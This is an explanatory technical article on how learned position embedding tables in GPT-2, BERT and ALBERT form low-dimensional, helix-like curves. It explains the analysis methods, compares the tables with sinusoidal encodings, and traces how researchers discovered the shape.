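# The helical structure of learned position embeddings in GPT-2, BERT and similar models

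## How GPT-2 and BERT are told where each token stands

GPT-2 and BERT are language models, neural networks that learn from large bodies of text to predict words from their context. Google published BERT in 2018, and OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019. Both models cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replace each token with a vector (a list of numbers), and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Both are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer layer handles all the tokens at once, so the order of computation doesn't convey word order. GPT-2 and BERT get word order mainly from a table with one vector for each position in the input. They learn these vectors in training, like their other parameters. Although nobody designed them to, GPT-2's learned vectors lie along a smooth,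 looping curve that researchers often call a helix.

### Why attention needs help with word order

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small), which work in parallel. Let xᵢ be the vector at place i. A head multiplies it by one learned matrix to obtain a query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, and by another to obtain a key, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ. The attention score from place i to place j is

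sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₕ

where the dot stands for the inner product and dₕ is the number of entries in a query, 64 in GPT-2 small. The head converts the scores of place i into positive weights that sum to one, then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. A high score means that place i takes much of its new information from place j.

In this formula i and j are only labels. The score depends on the contents of the two vectors, so if they contain no information about position, position cannot affect the score. Shuffling the input therefore shuffles the outputs in the same way without changing them. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as Attn(ΠX) = Π Attn(X), where the rows of X are the token vectors and Π is any reordering of the rows. The feed-forward blocks that follow attention in each layer cannot add position information, because they apply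 the same function to each position separately. Without position information, a model would compute the same vector for "bites" in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

The exception is a model with a causal mask, such as GPT-2. The mask sets the attention score to minus infinity for every later place, so each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. "Bites" then attends to "dog" in one sentence and to "man" in the other, so the model can distinguish the two. Li points out that this sort of mask supplies a direction but no fine measure of distance. A single first-layer head still receives the earlier tokens as an unordered collection. BERT has no causal mask, because Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built it to use the context on both sides of a word. Without its position vectors, BERT has no access to word order.

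### The position table and the residual stream

Both models deal with the problem by addition. The input vector at place i is

xᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ

where eᵢ is the token embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token wherever it occurs, and pᵢ is the position vector, row i of the position table. If "the" stands at place 7 in one text and at place 8 in another, its two input vectors differ by exactly p₈ − p₇. BERT adds one more learned vector, the segment embedding, which marks whether a token belongs to the first or the second of two passages.

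The configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation gives GPT-2 small 1,024 positions and vectors of 768 entries, so its position table holds 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 numbers. BERT base uses vectors of the same size but accepts only 512 tokens, so its table is half as large. In both models the table accounts for less than 1% of the parameters. The table also limits input length. GPT-2 small's rows are numbered 0 to 1,023, so it has no row for a 1,025th token.

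The architecture does not require neighbouring rows to be similar. In OpenAI's code for GPT-2 (DagsHub hosts a copy), every entry of the table starts as a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The initial rows are therefore almost perpendicular to one another, and the row for position 500 is no closer to the row for 501 than to the row for 3. Any real regularity in the finished table must come from training. BERT's later rows were trained for fewer steps than its earlier ones. To save computation, Devlin and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens for the first 90% of the training steps and sequences of 512 for the last 10%, so the rows for positions 128 to 511 had about 100,000 steps of training out of a million.

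The sum of token embedding and position vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each place. Every attention or feed-forward block reads from this vector and adds an update to it. In GPT-2 one such step is

x ← x + Block(LayerNorm(x))

After 12 layers the stream at a given place is still the token embedding, plus the position vector, plus 24 updates. An update can cancel part of the position vector, but no step overwrites it. LayerNorm is the operation

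LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the 768 entries of x, ε is a tiny constant, g and b are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Before g and b act, the result has a length of about √768, or 27.7, whatever the length of x. Doubling x makes practically no difference. An attention head therefore works from the direction of the sum, and the weight that a position vector carries depends on its length relative to the token embedding beside it. BERT keeps the arrangement of the original transformer, LayerNorm(x + Block(x)), which rescales the stream after each block instead of before it.

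Substituting e + p into the attention score shows where position enters. Leave LayerNorm and constant terms aside and write M for the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The score in the first layer, apart from the division by √dₕ, then becomes

eᵢᵀM eⱼ + eᵢᵀM pⱼ + pᵢᵀM eⱼ + pᵢᵀM pⱼ

The term eᵢᵀM eⱼ compares the two tokens. The two mixed terms compare a token with a position, so a head can favour a certain word when attending from a given position, or a certain position when attending from a given word. The term pᵢᵀM pⱼ depends only on the two positions, so it lets a head attend to the previous token, whatever that token is.

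### Tools for reading the table

A table of 786,432 numbers is too large to read by eye, but a toy table with four rows and three columns is enough to show how researchers analyse the real ones.

| Place | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

In the first two columns, each row is a quarter turn around a circle from the one before, while the third column changes sign at every row. By contrast, a table could place the four positions on a straight line, at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along a single direction.

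The inner product of two rows is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For places 0 and 1 it is 2·0 + 0·2 + 1·(−1) = −1. A large positive value means that the rows point in similar directions, and zero means that they are perpendicular. The Gram matrix, PPᵀ for a position table P, collects the inner products of all pairs:

| | Place 0 | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
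| Place 0 | 5 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Place 1 | −1 | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| Place 2 | −3 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Place 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 5 |

The value is the same along each diagonal: 5 for a place with itself, −1 for places one step apart, and −3 for places two steps apart. This property is called distance-dependent similarity, or translation invariance. The straight line does not have it, since its three pairs of neighbours have inner products of 3, −1 and 3. Many studies first divide each inner product by the lengths of the two rows to get the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) and *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) both plot cosine similarities for learned tables.

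Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the rows vary most. It subtracts the average row (zero in the toy table), finds the direction with the greatest spread, then the direction with the greatest spread among those perpendicular to it, and so on. Spread here means the sum of the squared coordinates along a direction. In the toy table it is 8 along column 1, 8 along column 2 and 4 along column 3, a total of 20. The three principal components therefore explain 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance, and a flat drawing of the first two would retain 80% of the spread but lose the alternation in column 3. The first two components tie because the circle is evenly sampled, and any two perpendicular directions in its plane would serve equally well. For the straight line, one component explains 100% of the variance.

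The principal components of a learned position table do not line up with its columns. To find them, one subtracts the average row from the table P and computes the eigenvectors of PᵀP. The choice of columns hardly matters here, because rotating the whole table would change its entries but not the Gram matrix or the explained variances.

The discrete Fourier transform treats each column as a signal that runs along position, and splits it into waves. For a table of N rows and a whole number k it computes

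Cₖ = Σₜ pₜ cos(2πkt/N) and Sₖ = Σₜ pₜ sin(2πkt/N)

with t running from 0 to N − 1. The frequency k counts full turns across the whole table, and the period is N/k tokens, so that a wave with k = 8 in GPT-2 small would repeat every 128 tokens. The squared lengths of Cₖ and Sₖ, suitably scaled, divide the total spread among the frequencies. In the toy table, columns 1 and 2 are a cosine and a sine that make one turn, and column 3 is a cosine that makes two. Frequency 1 holds 80% of the spread and frequency 2 holds 20%.

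The straight line gives the same split, 80% and 20%. The transform treats a table as if its last row led back to its first, so it needs waves to reproduce the jump from 3 back to −3. Strong low frequencies are therefore weak evidence that a curve really turns. The two toy tables have clearly different Gram matrices and principal components, which is a reason to use these tools together.

### The fixed sinusoidal encoding

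Vaswani and colleagues did not learn the position vectors of their main model. They computed them from a formula, which has since served as the hand-designed scheme against which researchers compare learned tables. For place t, vectors of d entries, and pairs of columns with numbers i from 0 to d/2 − 1:

PE(t, 2i) = sin(t / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(t, 2i+1) = cos(t / 10000^(2i/d))

Each pair of columns turns like the hand of a clock, in Li's comparison, with fast hands for distinguishing neighbouring tokens and slow hands for longer stretches. When d is 8, there are four hands, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, giving periods of about 6, 63, 628 and 6,283 tokens. In a wide model, the periods form a geometric progression from 2π to nearly 10000 · 2π tokens. In a table of GPT-2's size filled this way, a little over half of the 384 pairs would complete a turn within the 1,024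 rows, and the rest would complete only part of one.

Moving k tokens along the text turns each hand by a fixed angle, wherever the move starts. One matrix, the same for all t, therefore carries PE(t) to PE(t + k). Vaswani and colleagues chose the formula because they expected this property to make it easy for the model to attend by relative position. The inner product of two rows follows from the same trigonometry:

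PE(m) · PE(n) = Σᵢ cos((m − n)θᵢ), with θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d)

The inner product of rows m and n in the sinusoidal table depends only on the distance between m and n, and all rows have the same length. Li cautions that the attention score does not use this inner product directly, because the token embeddings and the matrices W_Q and W_K come in between, and that the model still has to learn to use this regularity.

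Vaswani and colleagues also tried a learned table and reported nearly identical results. They kept the sinusoids because a formula gives a vector for any position, which might let a model handle texts longer than those it was trained on. Wang and Chen trace the idea of a learned table to a 2017 convolutional translation model.

### Which models learn a table

BERT and GPT-2 instead learned their tables of position embeddings. Several later models did the same, including RoBERTa (BERT with a revised training procedure), ALBERT (a more compact relative of BERT) and GPT-Neo (an open model from the research group EleutherAI). Luo and Love add two models from Meta: OPT, which was trained on general text, and Galactica, which was trained on academic papers.

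Most current large language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead of a position table. RoPE leaves the input vector unchanged and rotates each query and key, two entries at a time, by angles proportional to position. When a head takes the inner product of a query at position m and a key at position n, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on n − m. Luo and Love list LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models that use RoPE. Li's survey, which draws on technical reports and published configurations up to August 2026, describes most open text-generating models since 2022 as using RoPE. Among the exceptions, BLOOM subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from the attention score, and Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding and relies on a recurrent component to track order. The developers of closed models such as GPT-4 have not disclosed which scheme they use.

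Learned position tables have become rare in new large models and are now mainly of scientific interest. Engineers built rotations into RoPE, but GPT-2's table began as random numbers, so its published weights show how the model learned to represent order without such a design.

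## How many dimensions the position table uses, and how they are kept apart from word meaning

Each row of GPT-2 small's position table has 768 entries but only has to identify one of 1,024 positions. A single column counting from 0 to 1,023 would be enough, leaving the other 767 to the token embeddings. The learned table uses more than one dimension, but it leaves most of them almost unused. This helps because GPT-2 adds the position vector to the token embedding and keeps no separate copy of either. If both kinds of vector varied along the same directions, one word at position 3 could give nearly the same sum as another word at position 6, and no later layer could reliably tell them apart.

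### Explained variance, rank and intrinsic dimension

"Low-dimensional" can refer to any of these quantities, and a single table can score very differently on them.

Explained variance comes from PCA. Once the average row has been subtracted, the table has singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ and so on, and the square of each one is the spread along the corresponding principal component. The share that the first k components explain is

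(s₁² + … + sₖ²) / (s₁² + … + s₇₆₈²)

Some researchers fix k and report the share. Others fix the share, often at 50%, and report the k that reaches it.

The rank of a table is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is also the number of perpendicular directions needed to rebuild the table exactly. Random starting values and noisy training steps make nearly all of a learned table's singular values nonzero, so its exact rank is uninformative. An estimated rank counts only the singular values above a threshold, or those before the curve of sorted values flattens out, so it depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses.

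The intrinsic dimension of a set, which may be curved, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. Any curve has an intrinsic dimension of one. A circle, for example, spans a plane, but an angle is enough to locate a point on it. In the previous section's four-row toy table, two principal components explain 80% of the variance and the rank is three, but a curve through the rows has an intrinsic dimension of one. PCA fits only flat subspaces, so it gives only an upper bound on intrinsic dimension, as Wennberg and Henter point out in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (2024). The measurements below concern how many flat dimensions the curve of position vectors occupies.

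### Measurements in GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

Three principal components hold about 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's position table. Training started from a table of independent random numbers. Random-matrix theory predicts that the top three components of a random table this size hold less than 1.5% of the variance, so training produced the concentration. The 90% figure is weaker evidence for any particular shape, because smooth random curves also have most of their variance in a few components.

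Wennberg and Henter applied PCA separately to the position table and the token embeddings of each of twelve published BERT and ALBERT models. ALBERT's embeddings have 128 entries in every model size, because ALBERT widens them in a later step, so an ALBERT table can have at most 128 components. BERT's position tables have 512 rows, so they can span at most 512 dimensions. The table below shows six of the models, with the fixed sinusoidal encoding for reference. N50% is the number of components needed to explain half of the variance.

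| Model | Position: top 3 | Position: top 10 | Position: N50% | Token: top 3 | Token: top 10 | Token: N50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base v2 | 44% | 100% | 4 | 11% | 21% | 39 |
| ALBERT xxlarge v2 | 29% | 72% | 6 | 7% | 18% | 39 |
| BERT base uncased | 25% | 62% | 8 | 9% | 12% | 185 |
| BERT base cased | 28% | 64% | 7 | 5% | 10% | 164 |
| BERT large uncased | 23% | 53% | 10 | 7% | 10% | 238 |
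| BERT large cased | 27% | 65% | 7 | 7% | 11% | 198 |
| Sinusoidal, 128 columns | 28% | 52% | 10 | – | – | – |

In all twelve models, 4 to 10 components explain half of the variance in the position vectors. Explaining half of the variance in the token vectors takes far more, 27 to 39 components in ALBERT and 164 to 238 in BERT. The position tables vary in how compact they are. Wennberg and Henter judge that the position vectors of the ALBERT v2 models lie almost entirely within 10 to 20 dimensions, whereas ten components of a BERT table leave 35% to 47% of the variance unexplained.

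Wennberg and Henter suggest that the number is ten because each component might work somewhat like a binary digit, and 512 positions (2⁹) would take about ten digits. The other models don't fit this explanation well. BERT also has 512 positions but spreads its variance over many more components, and GPT-2 small has twice as many positions but needs only three components for 90% of the variance.

Wang and Chen had found the same ordering in 2020 with a singular value decomposition. GPT-2's table and the sinusoidal one needed few directions, RoBERTa's needed more, and BERT's needed by far the most. They took this as a sign that BERT and RoBERTa, which read text in both directions, might store richer information than position alone. But noise also increases the number of directions needed, and BERT's training gives reasons to expect noise. The similarities between BERT's position vectors break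 off at position 128, where the short sequences of the first training stage ended. Rows on either side of the break do not continue one curve, so representing them takes extra directions. The break is only part of the explanation. Wang and Chen trained a simplified RoBERTa with shorter sequences and a batch size of 256 sequences per training step, compared with up to 8,192 for the full RoBERTa. Its similarity pattern resembled BERT's but had no break, and they inferred that large batches give clearer position vectors.

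### Why three components and thirty directions are both right

A plot of GPT-2 small's singular values suggests that about 30 directions, rather than three, are needed to capture the position table very well. The number depends on how much of the table the directions must capture. If three components hold 90% of the variance, they miss 10% of the squared length, so the missing part of a typical row is about 32% (√0.1) as long as the row's deviation from the average. Thirty directions recover most of that part. Variance alone doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses it, because an attention head can multiply a small component by a large weight.

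The number of dimensions found also depends on centring. PCA subtracts the average row, but a singular value decomposition of the raw table does not, so it counts the average row as a direction of its own. If we add 10 to every entry in the first column of the toy table, the principal components still explain 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance, because centring removes the shift. Without centring, the first direction alone accounts for 408 of the total sum of squares of 420, or 97%.

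The result also depends on which rows are included. Row 0 of GPT-2's table is an outlier, so analyses often leave it out. The first hundred or so rows also depart from the pattern of the rest. Leaving them out substantially raises the three-component share, but it also slightly changes the three best directions, so percentages for different sets of rows describe slightly different subspaces.

### A few dozen coordinates carry most of the position information

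None of these figures depends on which of the 768 columns hold the position information. In GPT-2 small, a small group of columns has entries that vary strongly with position, and the entries in the rest stay near zero. The leading position directions concentrate on roughly 40 columns, whereas a three-dimensional subspace at a random angle would involve practically all 768.

The blog post *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* tests whether the other coordinates matter. It ranks the 768 coordinates by the length (norm) of their columns in the position table, sets chosen entries to zero, and measures the change in GPT-2's loss (its average penalty for poor predictions of the next token). Keeping only the top 60 coordinates leaves the loss nearly unchanged, so about 92% of the table's entries are almost dispensable. This is better evidence than a variance figure because it measures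 the effect on predictions.

The post also deletes the token embeddings' entries in the same coordinates. Deleting the entries in the top 30 or so slightly lowers the loss, but the loss rises as the deletion extends to more coordinates. Training could not find this improvement because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score candidates for the next token, while the experiment changes only the input side. The post suggests that token entries in these coordinates interfere with position on the input side but remain useful on the output side, so the shared matrix is a compromise.

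The harm from making both deletions together is close to the sum of the harms from making each one alone. The post ends up with about 55 coordinates for position, 40 that carry little position information and some dispensable token information, and 670 for tokens. Adding the position and token embeddings therefore works much like placing a short position vector and a long token vector side by side.

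### Position occupies the weakest token directions

A comparison of the two tables' singular directions gives the same picture without reference to columns. Let v₁ to v₇₆₈ be the singular directions of the token embedding matrix, from the strongest to the weakest, and let Π be the projection onto the top 30 directions of the position table. The number

vⱼᵀ Π vⱼ

lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of vⱼ that falls within the position subspace. The 768 shares must add up to 30, so their average is about 0.04. In GPT-2 small, the large values gather at the weak end of the list. The position vectors mostly occupy directions in which one token embedding hardly differs from another. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* reports a similar result for single coordinates: the 50 or so that matter most for position project almost exclusively onto the 100 or so weakest token directions.

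Comparing the vectors directly supports this. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the largest cosine similarity between a token embedding and a position vector is 0.15. That pair involves a glitch token, one so rare in the training text that the model never learned to handle it properly. On its own, though, a small cosine is weak evidence that training separated the two sets, because random vectors with 768 entries are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. GPT-2 small has about 51 million pairs of a token and a position, and among that many independent random pairs the largest cosine would be about 0.2. The overlap with the weakest token directions is stronger evidence, because the position vectors would not lie there by chance.

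The first layer's feed-forward block also reflects this separation. It responds strongly to the main token directions and hardly at all to the main position directions, so it processes a word in nearly the same way at any position.

### Constant length and LayerNorm

Perpendicular directions would be enough to keep word and position apart if every later step were linear. LayerNorm is not linear, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole sum. Suppose that the entries of e and p each average zero, and leave aside the constants ε, g and b. Then

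LayerNorm(e + p) = √768 · (e + p) / |e + p|

where |x| is the length of x. The token contributes √768 · e / |e + p|, so its contribution depends on p as well. The same word could reach the attention heads at full strength in one place and at half strength in another.

Gibson shows how GPT-2 could largely avoid this. The square of the divisor is

|e + p|² = |e|² + |p|² + 2 e·p

If e and p are perpendicular, the last term is zero. If every position vector also has the same length C, the divisor becomes √(|e|² + C²), which does not depend on position. Suppose a token embedding has length 4 and the position vectors have length 3. The sum then has length 5 at every position, so LayerNorm always multiplies the token embedding by √768 / 5. If one position vector had length 7.5 instead, the sum there would have length 8.5, and the token's contribution would be about 41% smaller.

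Both conditions hold approximately. Gibson plotted the lengths of the position vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found that the variance of the entries within each position vector, which LayerNorm uses, is constant for most positions. They also found that the covariance between token and position entries is on average 46 times smaller than the variance of a token embedding. Covariance of that size changes LayerNorm's divisor by about 2% at most.

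The exceptions are at the two ends of the table. The last row, row 1,023, has an unusually low variance, which Kamoda and colleagues attribute to a lack of training. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next token, and a 1,024-token sequence has no 1,025th token to predict. The causal mask also prevents earlier positions from reading the last one, so the last row has no effect on the training loss. A row that keeps its random starting values has a length of only about 0.28.

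The first row has an exceptionally high variance, so the token there reaches the first attention layer in weakened form. Kamoda and colleagues interpret this as a way of turning on attention to the first position. Before the division, the position part of the score for attending there is negative. Dividing it by a large number brings it closer to zero, which raises it relative to other scores. The first token can then serve as an attention sink, which takes up attention when a head has no more relevant token to attend to. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) adds that in layers 4 to 11, the first position's keys point the same way as the constant part of the queries, while the keys of other positions tend to point the opposite way.

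Gibson's argument removes only half of the entanglement, because the position vector's contribution, √768 · p / √(|e|² + C²), still depends on the token. The longer the token embedding, the weaker the position signal. Embeddings do differ in length, and Kamoda and colleagues found that rarer tokens have embeddings with higher variance, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between frequency and variance. For example, *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* estimated one head's attention scores by using the average token variance for every token, and the estimates came out 0.5 to 1 too low throughout. In one pair, " 19" and " century", both tokens had less variance than average, so their position signals were stronger than estimated. Such errors change the attention weights only to the extent that they vary from token to token.

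The argument also does not establish that LayerNorm causes the constant lengths. The squared length of a position vector is its inner product with itself, which is the similarity at distance zero. If similarity depends only on distance, all rows therefore have the same length, as they do in the sinusoidal table. Whatever pushes GPT-2 towards this kind of similarity would also make the lengths equal.

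### The sparse coordinates and the average token embedding

There is no settled explanation for why position information is concentrated in a few dozen coordinates. Attention and feed-forward blocks multiply the stream by full matrices, which can read a direction at any angle as easily as a single coordinate. LayerNorm does scale each coordinate separately, through the gain vector g, and in GPT-2 small the gains before the first attention layer reduce the coordinates where position is strong. But the model could do the same without the gain. Kamoda and colleagues fold it into the query, key and value matrices without changing the output, and those matrices could just as well reduce a subspace that isn't aligned with the coordinates. If the gain causes the concentration, it must do so by making the sparse arrangement easier to learn.

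Another candidate is dropout, which also acts on single coordinates, setting a random 10% of the entries of e + p to zero during training. *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* suggests, without proof, that the position table stores the same few patterns many times over, with positive and negative entries in balance, so that random deletions disturb LayerNorm's mean and variance as little as possible. Dropout would explain why position takes up dozens of coordinates instead of three. If k coordinates share a vector's squared length equally, the fraction of it that survives dropout has a standard deviation of √(0.09/k), which is 17 percentage points for three coordinates and 4 for sixty. But it is only 1 point for all 768, so if dropout were the only factor, the position information should spread further than it does. Something else, perhaps interference with the token embeddings,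 would have to confine it.

In the coordinates where position is strong, the token embeddings vary little from token to token, but in many of these coordinates their average is far from zero. The strongest singular direction of the token embedding matrix is almost exactly the direction of the average token embedding. This probably explains why the position subspace, which overlaps heavily with the weakest singular directions of the token embeddings, also overlaps slightly with the strongest.

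An offset that all tokens share does not obscure differences in word meaning. Its division between the two tables is arbitrary, because adding a fixed vector to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves each sum e + p unchanged. GPT-2 uses the token embeddings again at the output, but there the shift changes the scores of all candidate tokens by the same amount, so their probabilities stay the same. The combined offset is not arbitrary, because it enters every sum and takes up part of the length that LayerNorm fixes. It is still unknown why training places so much of this offset in the coordinates that carry position.

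## What kind of curve the position vectors trace

The rows of GPT-2 small's position table, plotted along their first three principal components, wind around an axis as they advance along it. This curve is usually called a helix. The low dimension alone doesn't imply that shape, since points in three dimensions could also form a straight line, a flat loop or a shapeless cloud. A helix describes most of the table well, but it fits the first hundred rows and the two end rows poorly, and the waves along the curve are not perfect sines.

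### Steady turning and steady advance

A circular helix has the shape of a coil spring. Its formula is

p(t) = (R cos ωt, R sin ωt, ht)

where t is the position, R is the radius, ω is the angle the curve turns per token, and h is the distance it advances per token along the axis. The curve completes a turn every 2π/ω tokens (with ω in radians). By then it has moved along the axis, so successive turns never meet.

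Moving k positions along a helix is the same operation wherever one starts. The addition formulas of trigonometry give

cos ω(t + k) = cos ωk · cos ωt − sin ωk · sin ωt

sin ω(t + k) = sin ωk · cos ωt + cos ωk · sin ωt

The factors cos ωk and sin ωk depend on k but not on t. Write Aₖ for the matrix that rotates by the angle ωk around the axis, and bₖ for the translation (0, 0, hk). Then, for every t,

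p(t + k) = Aₖ p(t) + bₖ

Suppose ω is 90°, R is 1 and h is 0.1. Two steps forward take (1, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0.2) and (0, 1, 0.1) to (0, −1, 0.3). Both moves reverse the sign of the first two coordinates and add 0.2 to the third. Vaswani and colleagues chose the fixed sinusoidal encoding because it also has this property, that a given number of steps applies the same transformation from any position. Their encoding has the rotations but no translation.

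The general form allows several rotations at different frequencies, together with a slow drift:

p(t) = c + Σⱼ Rⱼ (cos ωⱼt · uⱼ + sin ωⱼt · vⱼ) + ht · w

Here c is a constant vector, and the uⱼ, vⱼ and w are perpendicular unit vectors. Moving k positions rotates the vector around c by an angle ωⱼk in each frequency's own plane and shifts it by hk along w, so the same transformation still works from every starting position. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) applies this form to numbers instead of positions. It fits one linear component and up to four sine-cosine pairs, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, to the vectors that the language model GPT-J computes for the numbers 0 to 99. With all four pairs, the fitted curve, which the paper calls a "helix", spans nine dimensions.

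### Lines, circles and Lissajous curves

Several simpler curves resemble a helix in some plots.

| Curve | Coordinates | One movement advances every point by k? | Do different positions share a point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ht | Yes, a translation | No |
| Circle | R cos ωt, R sin ωt | Yes, a rotation | Yes, after a full turn |
| Helix | R cos ωt, R sin ωt, ht | Yes, a rotation with a translation | No |
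| Lissajous curve | R cos ω₁t, R sin ω₂t | No | Yes, where it crosses itself |

The straight line passes the shift test as well as the helix does, so the identity alone can't explain why a model would learn a curve that turns. On a circle with a period of 128 tokens, positions 10 and 138 would have the same vector, so the model could not tell them apart. An arc of less than one full turn avoids this. Wennberg and Henter plotted the position vectors of ALBERT base v2 along their first two principal components and found a nearly circular curve that almost completes one turn between positions 0 and 511. Along other pairs of components, the curve completes several turns over the same range. ALBERT's curve is therefore better described as several circles at once than as a coil around a straight axis.

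Plotting two sine waves of different frequencies against each other gives a Lissajous curve. For example, x = cos t and y = sin 2t draw a figure eight. The curve passes through its centre at t = π/2 and t = 3π/2, leaving in a different direction each time. No fixed rule based only on the current point can produce both next steps, so the shift identity fails.

A curve with several rotations can look like a Lissajous figure in a flat plot that takes one coordinate from each of two rotations. The plotted curve can cross itself at the centre, but the missing half of each sine-cosine pair would separate the two passes. Pairs of active columns in GPT-2 small's position table look a little like Lissajous figures. This is consistent with a helix and, if anything, suggests more than one frequency, because a single rotation without drift would draw only ellipses.

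### A straight axis makes some vectors longer than others

The position vectors on a strict helix cannot all be exactly the same length. If the helix has a radius of 1, an axis running from −1 to 1 and a whole number of turns, its cosine and sine coordinates each have a variance of 1/2, and its axis coordinate, which is evenly spread, has a variance of 1/3. The total is 4/3, of which the three directions hold 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. With eight turns, PCA would report about 38%, 37.5% and 24%, because the sine and axis coordinates are slightly correlated and PCA merges the shared part into one component.

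The length of a vector on this curve is √(1 + z²), where z is its place along the axis. It is 1 in the middle and √2, or 1.41, at both ends. The inner product of two vectors shows the same problem in another form:

p(s) · p(t) = R² cos ω(s − t) + h²st

Positions are numbered from the middle of the axis. The first term depends only on the distance between the two positions, but the second depends on where they are. Any two points k steps apart on a helix are separated by the same straight-line distance, but their inner product in the Gram matrix also depends on where they are, unless the drift is negligible.

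Shortening the axis reduces the variation in length but makes the axis almost invisible in the plot. To keep all lengths within 5% of the shortest, the axis could be no longer than 0.64, and it would account for only about 3% of the variance. Gibson found that GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100 positions. A plot of the table still shows an axis, though, so the strict description must be wrong in some respect.

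A nonzero mean vector c would make the vector lengths more nearly equal. If c is perpendicular to the rest of the curve and has length 3, the lengths in the example run from √10 to √11, a difference of 5%. PCA subtracts the mean, so a plot of the principal components would look the same. But GPT-2 small doesn't have such a large mean. The averages of its columns are somewhat smaller than their standard deviations, so the squared length of its mean vector is less than the total variance, which is 4/3 in the example. Even at that limit, the lengths would run from 1.53 to 1.83, a difference of 20%.

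A curved axis does better. Bend the straight axis into a half-circle of radius 1, which still spans a distance of 2, and let the coil turn in a plane perpendicular to both of the half-circle's directions:

p(t) = (cos ωt, sin ωt, cos πt/N, sin πt/N)

Every vector now has length √2. The first three coordinates each account for 31% of the variance and the fourth for 6%, so a three-dimensional plot would retain 94% of the variance and show a coil around an apparently straight axis. The only visible difference would be that the turns crowd together towards both ends, where the half-circle runs nearly parallel to the hidden direction. The half-circle also gives the curve a nonzero mean, of length 0.64, without any further assumption.

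This example is constructed, not fitted to GPT-2's weights, but it shows that "a helix in three dimensions" and "several rotations in more dimensions" can describe the same table. An apparent axis in a plot may be one coordinate of a rotation too slow to complete a turn.

### How researchers found the shape

The early clues came from partial views of GPT-2's position embedding table. A Reddit user pointed out that many of its columns look like sine waves when plotted against position. Lukas Finnveden noticed that the cosine similarity between rows rises and falls periodically with the distance between their positions.

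Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, credit Adam Scherlis and Adam Yedidia with establishing the helical form. Scherlis wrote his notes at Redwood Research in December 2021 and published them a year later. He studied the weights of GPT-2 small without running the model. He plotted the columns of the position table and described single columns as roughly sinusoidal and pairs as resembling Lissajous figures.

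In July 2023, Yedidia plotted the table's first three principal components, leaving out position 0 and colouring each point by its position. The points formed a coil running from the start of the context to its end. The coil explains both earlier clues. Each column of the table is approximately a fixed mixture of the three components, so it shows the same waves. After a full turn, the curve returns to the same side of the axis, so the similarity between rows rises again.

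A month before Yedidia's plots, *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) reported a helix in a transformer with an encoder and a decoder, in the part of the vectors that still encoded position after the deep layers. Because the model received fixed sinusoids as input, the result shows that rotations can survive many layers of processing, but gives no evidence about whether training would create them. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) plots the position-dependent part of the vectors inside several models. BERT's plot has a more complex circular shape than the others, which the paper tentatively attributes to BERT's different training objective.

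The blog post *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports a helix in a much smaller network, which has two layers of attention and no feed-forward blocks. The inner product between two of its position vectors first falls and then oscillates as the positions get farther apart. Position embeddings can therefore form a helix without feed-forward blocks or GPT-2's depth.

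Ning and colleagues looked beyond the first three components by reducing GPT-2's vectors to six dimensions and plotting all 15 pairs of dimensions. They saw a clear pattern along position in every pair and concluded that the curve extends through many dimensions. A single coil around a straight axis would occupy only three dimensions, so the result favours the general form with several rotations.

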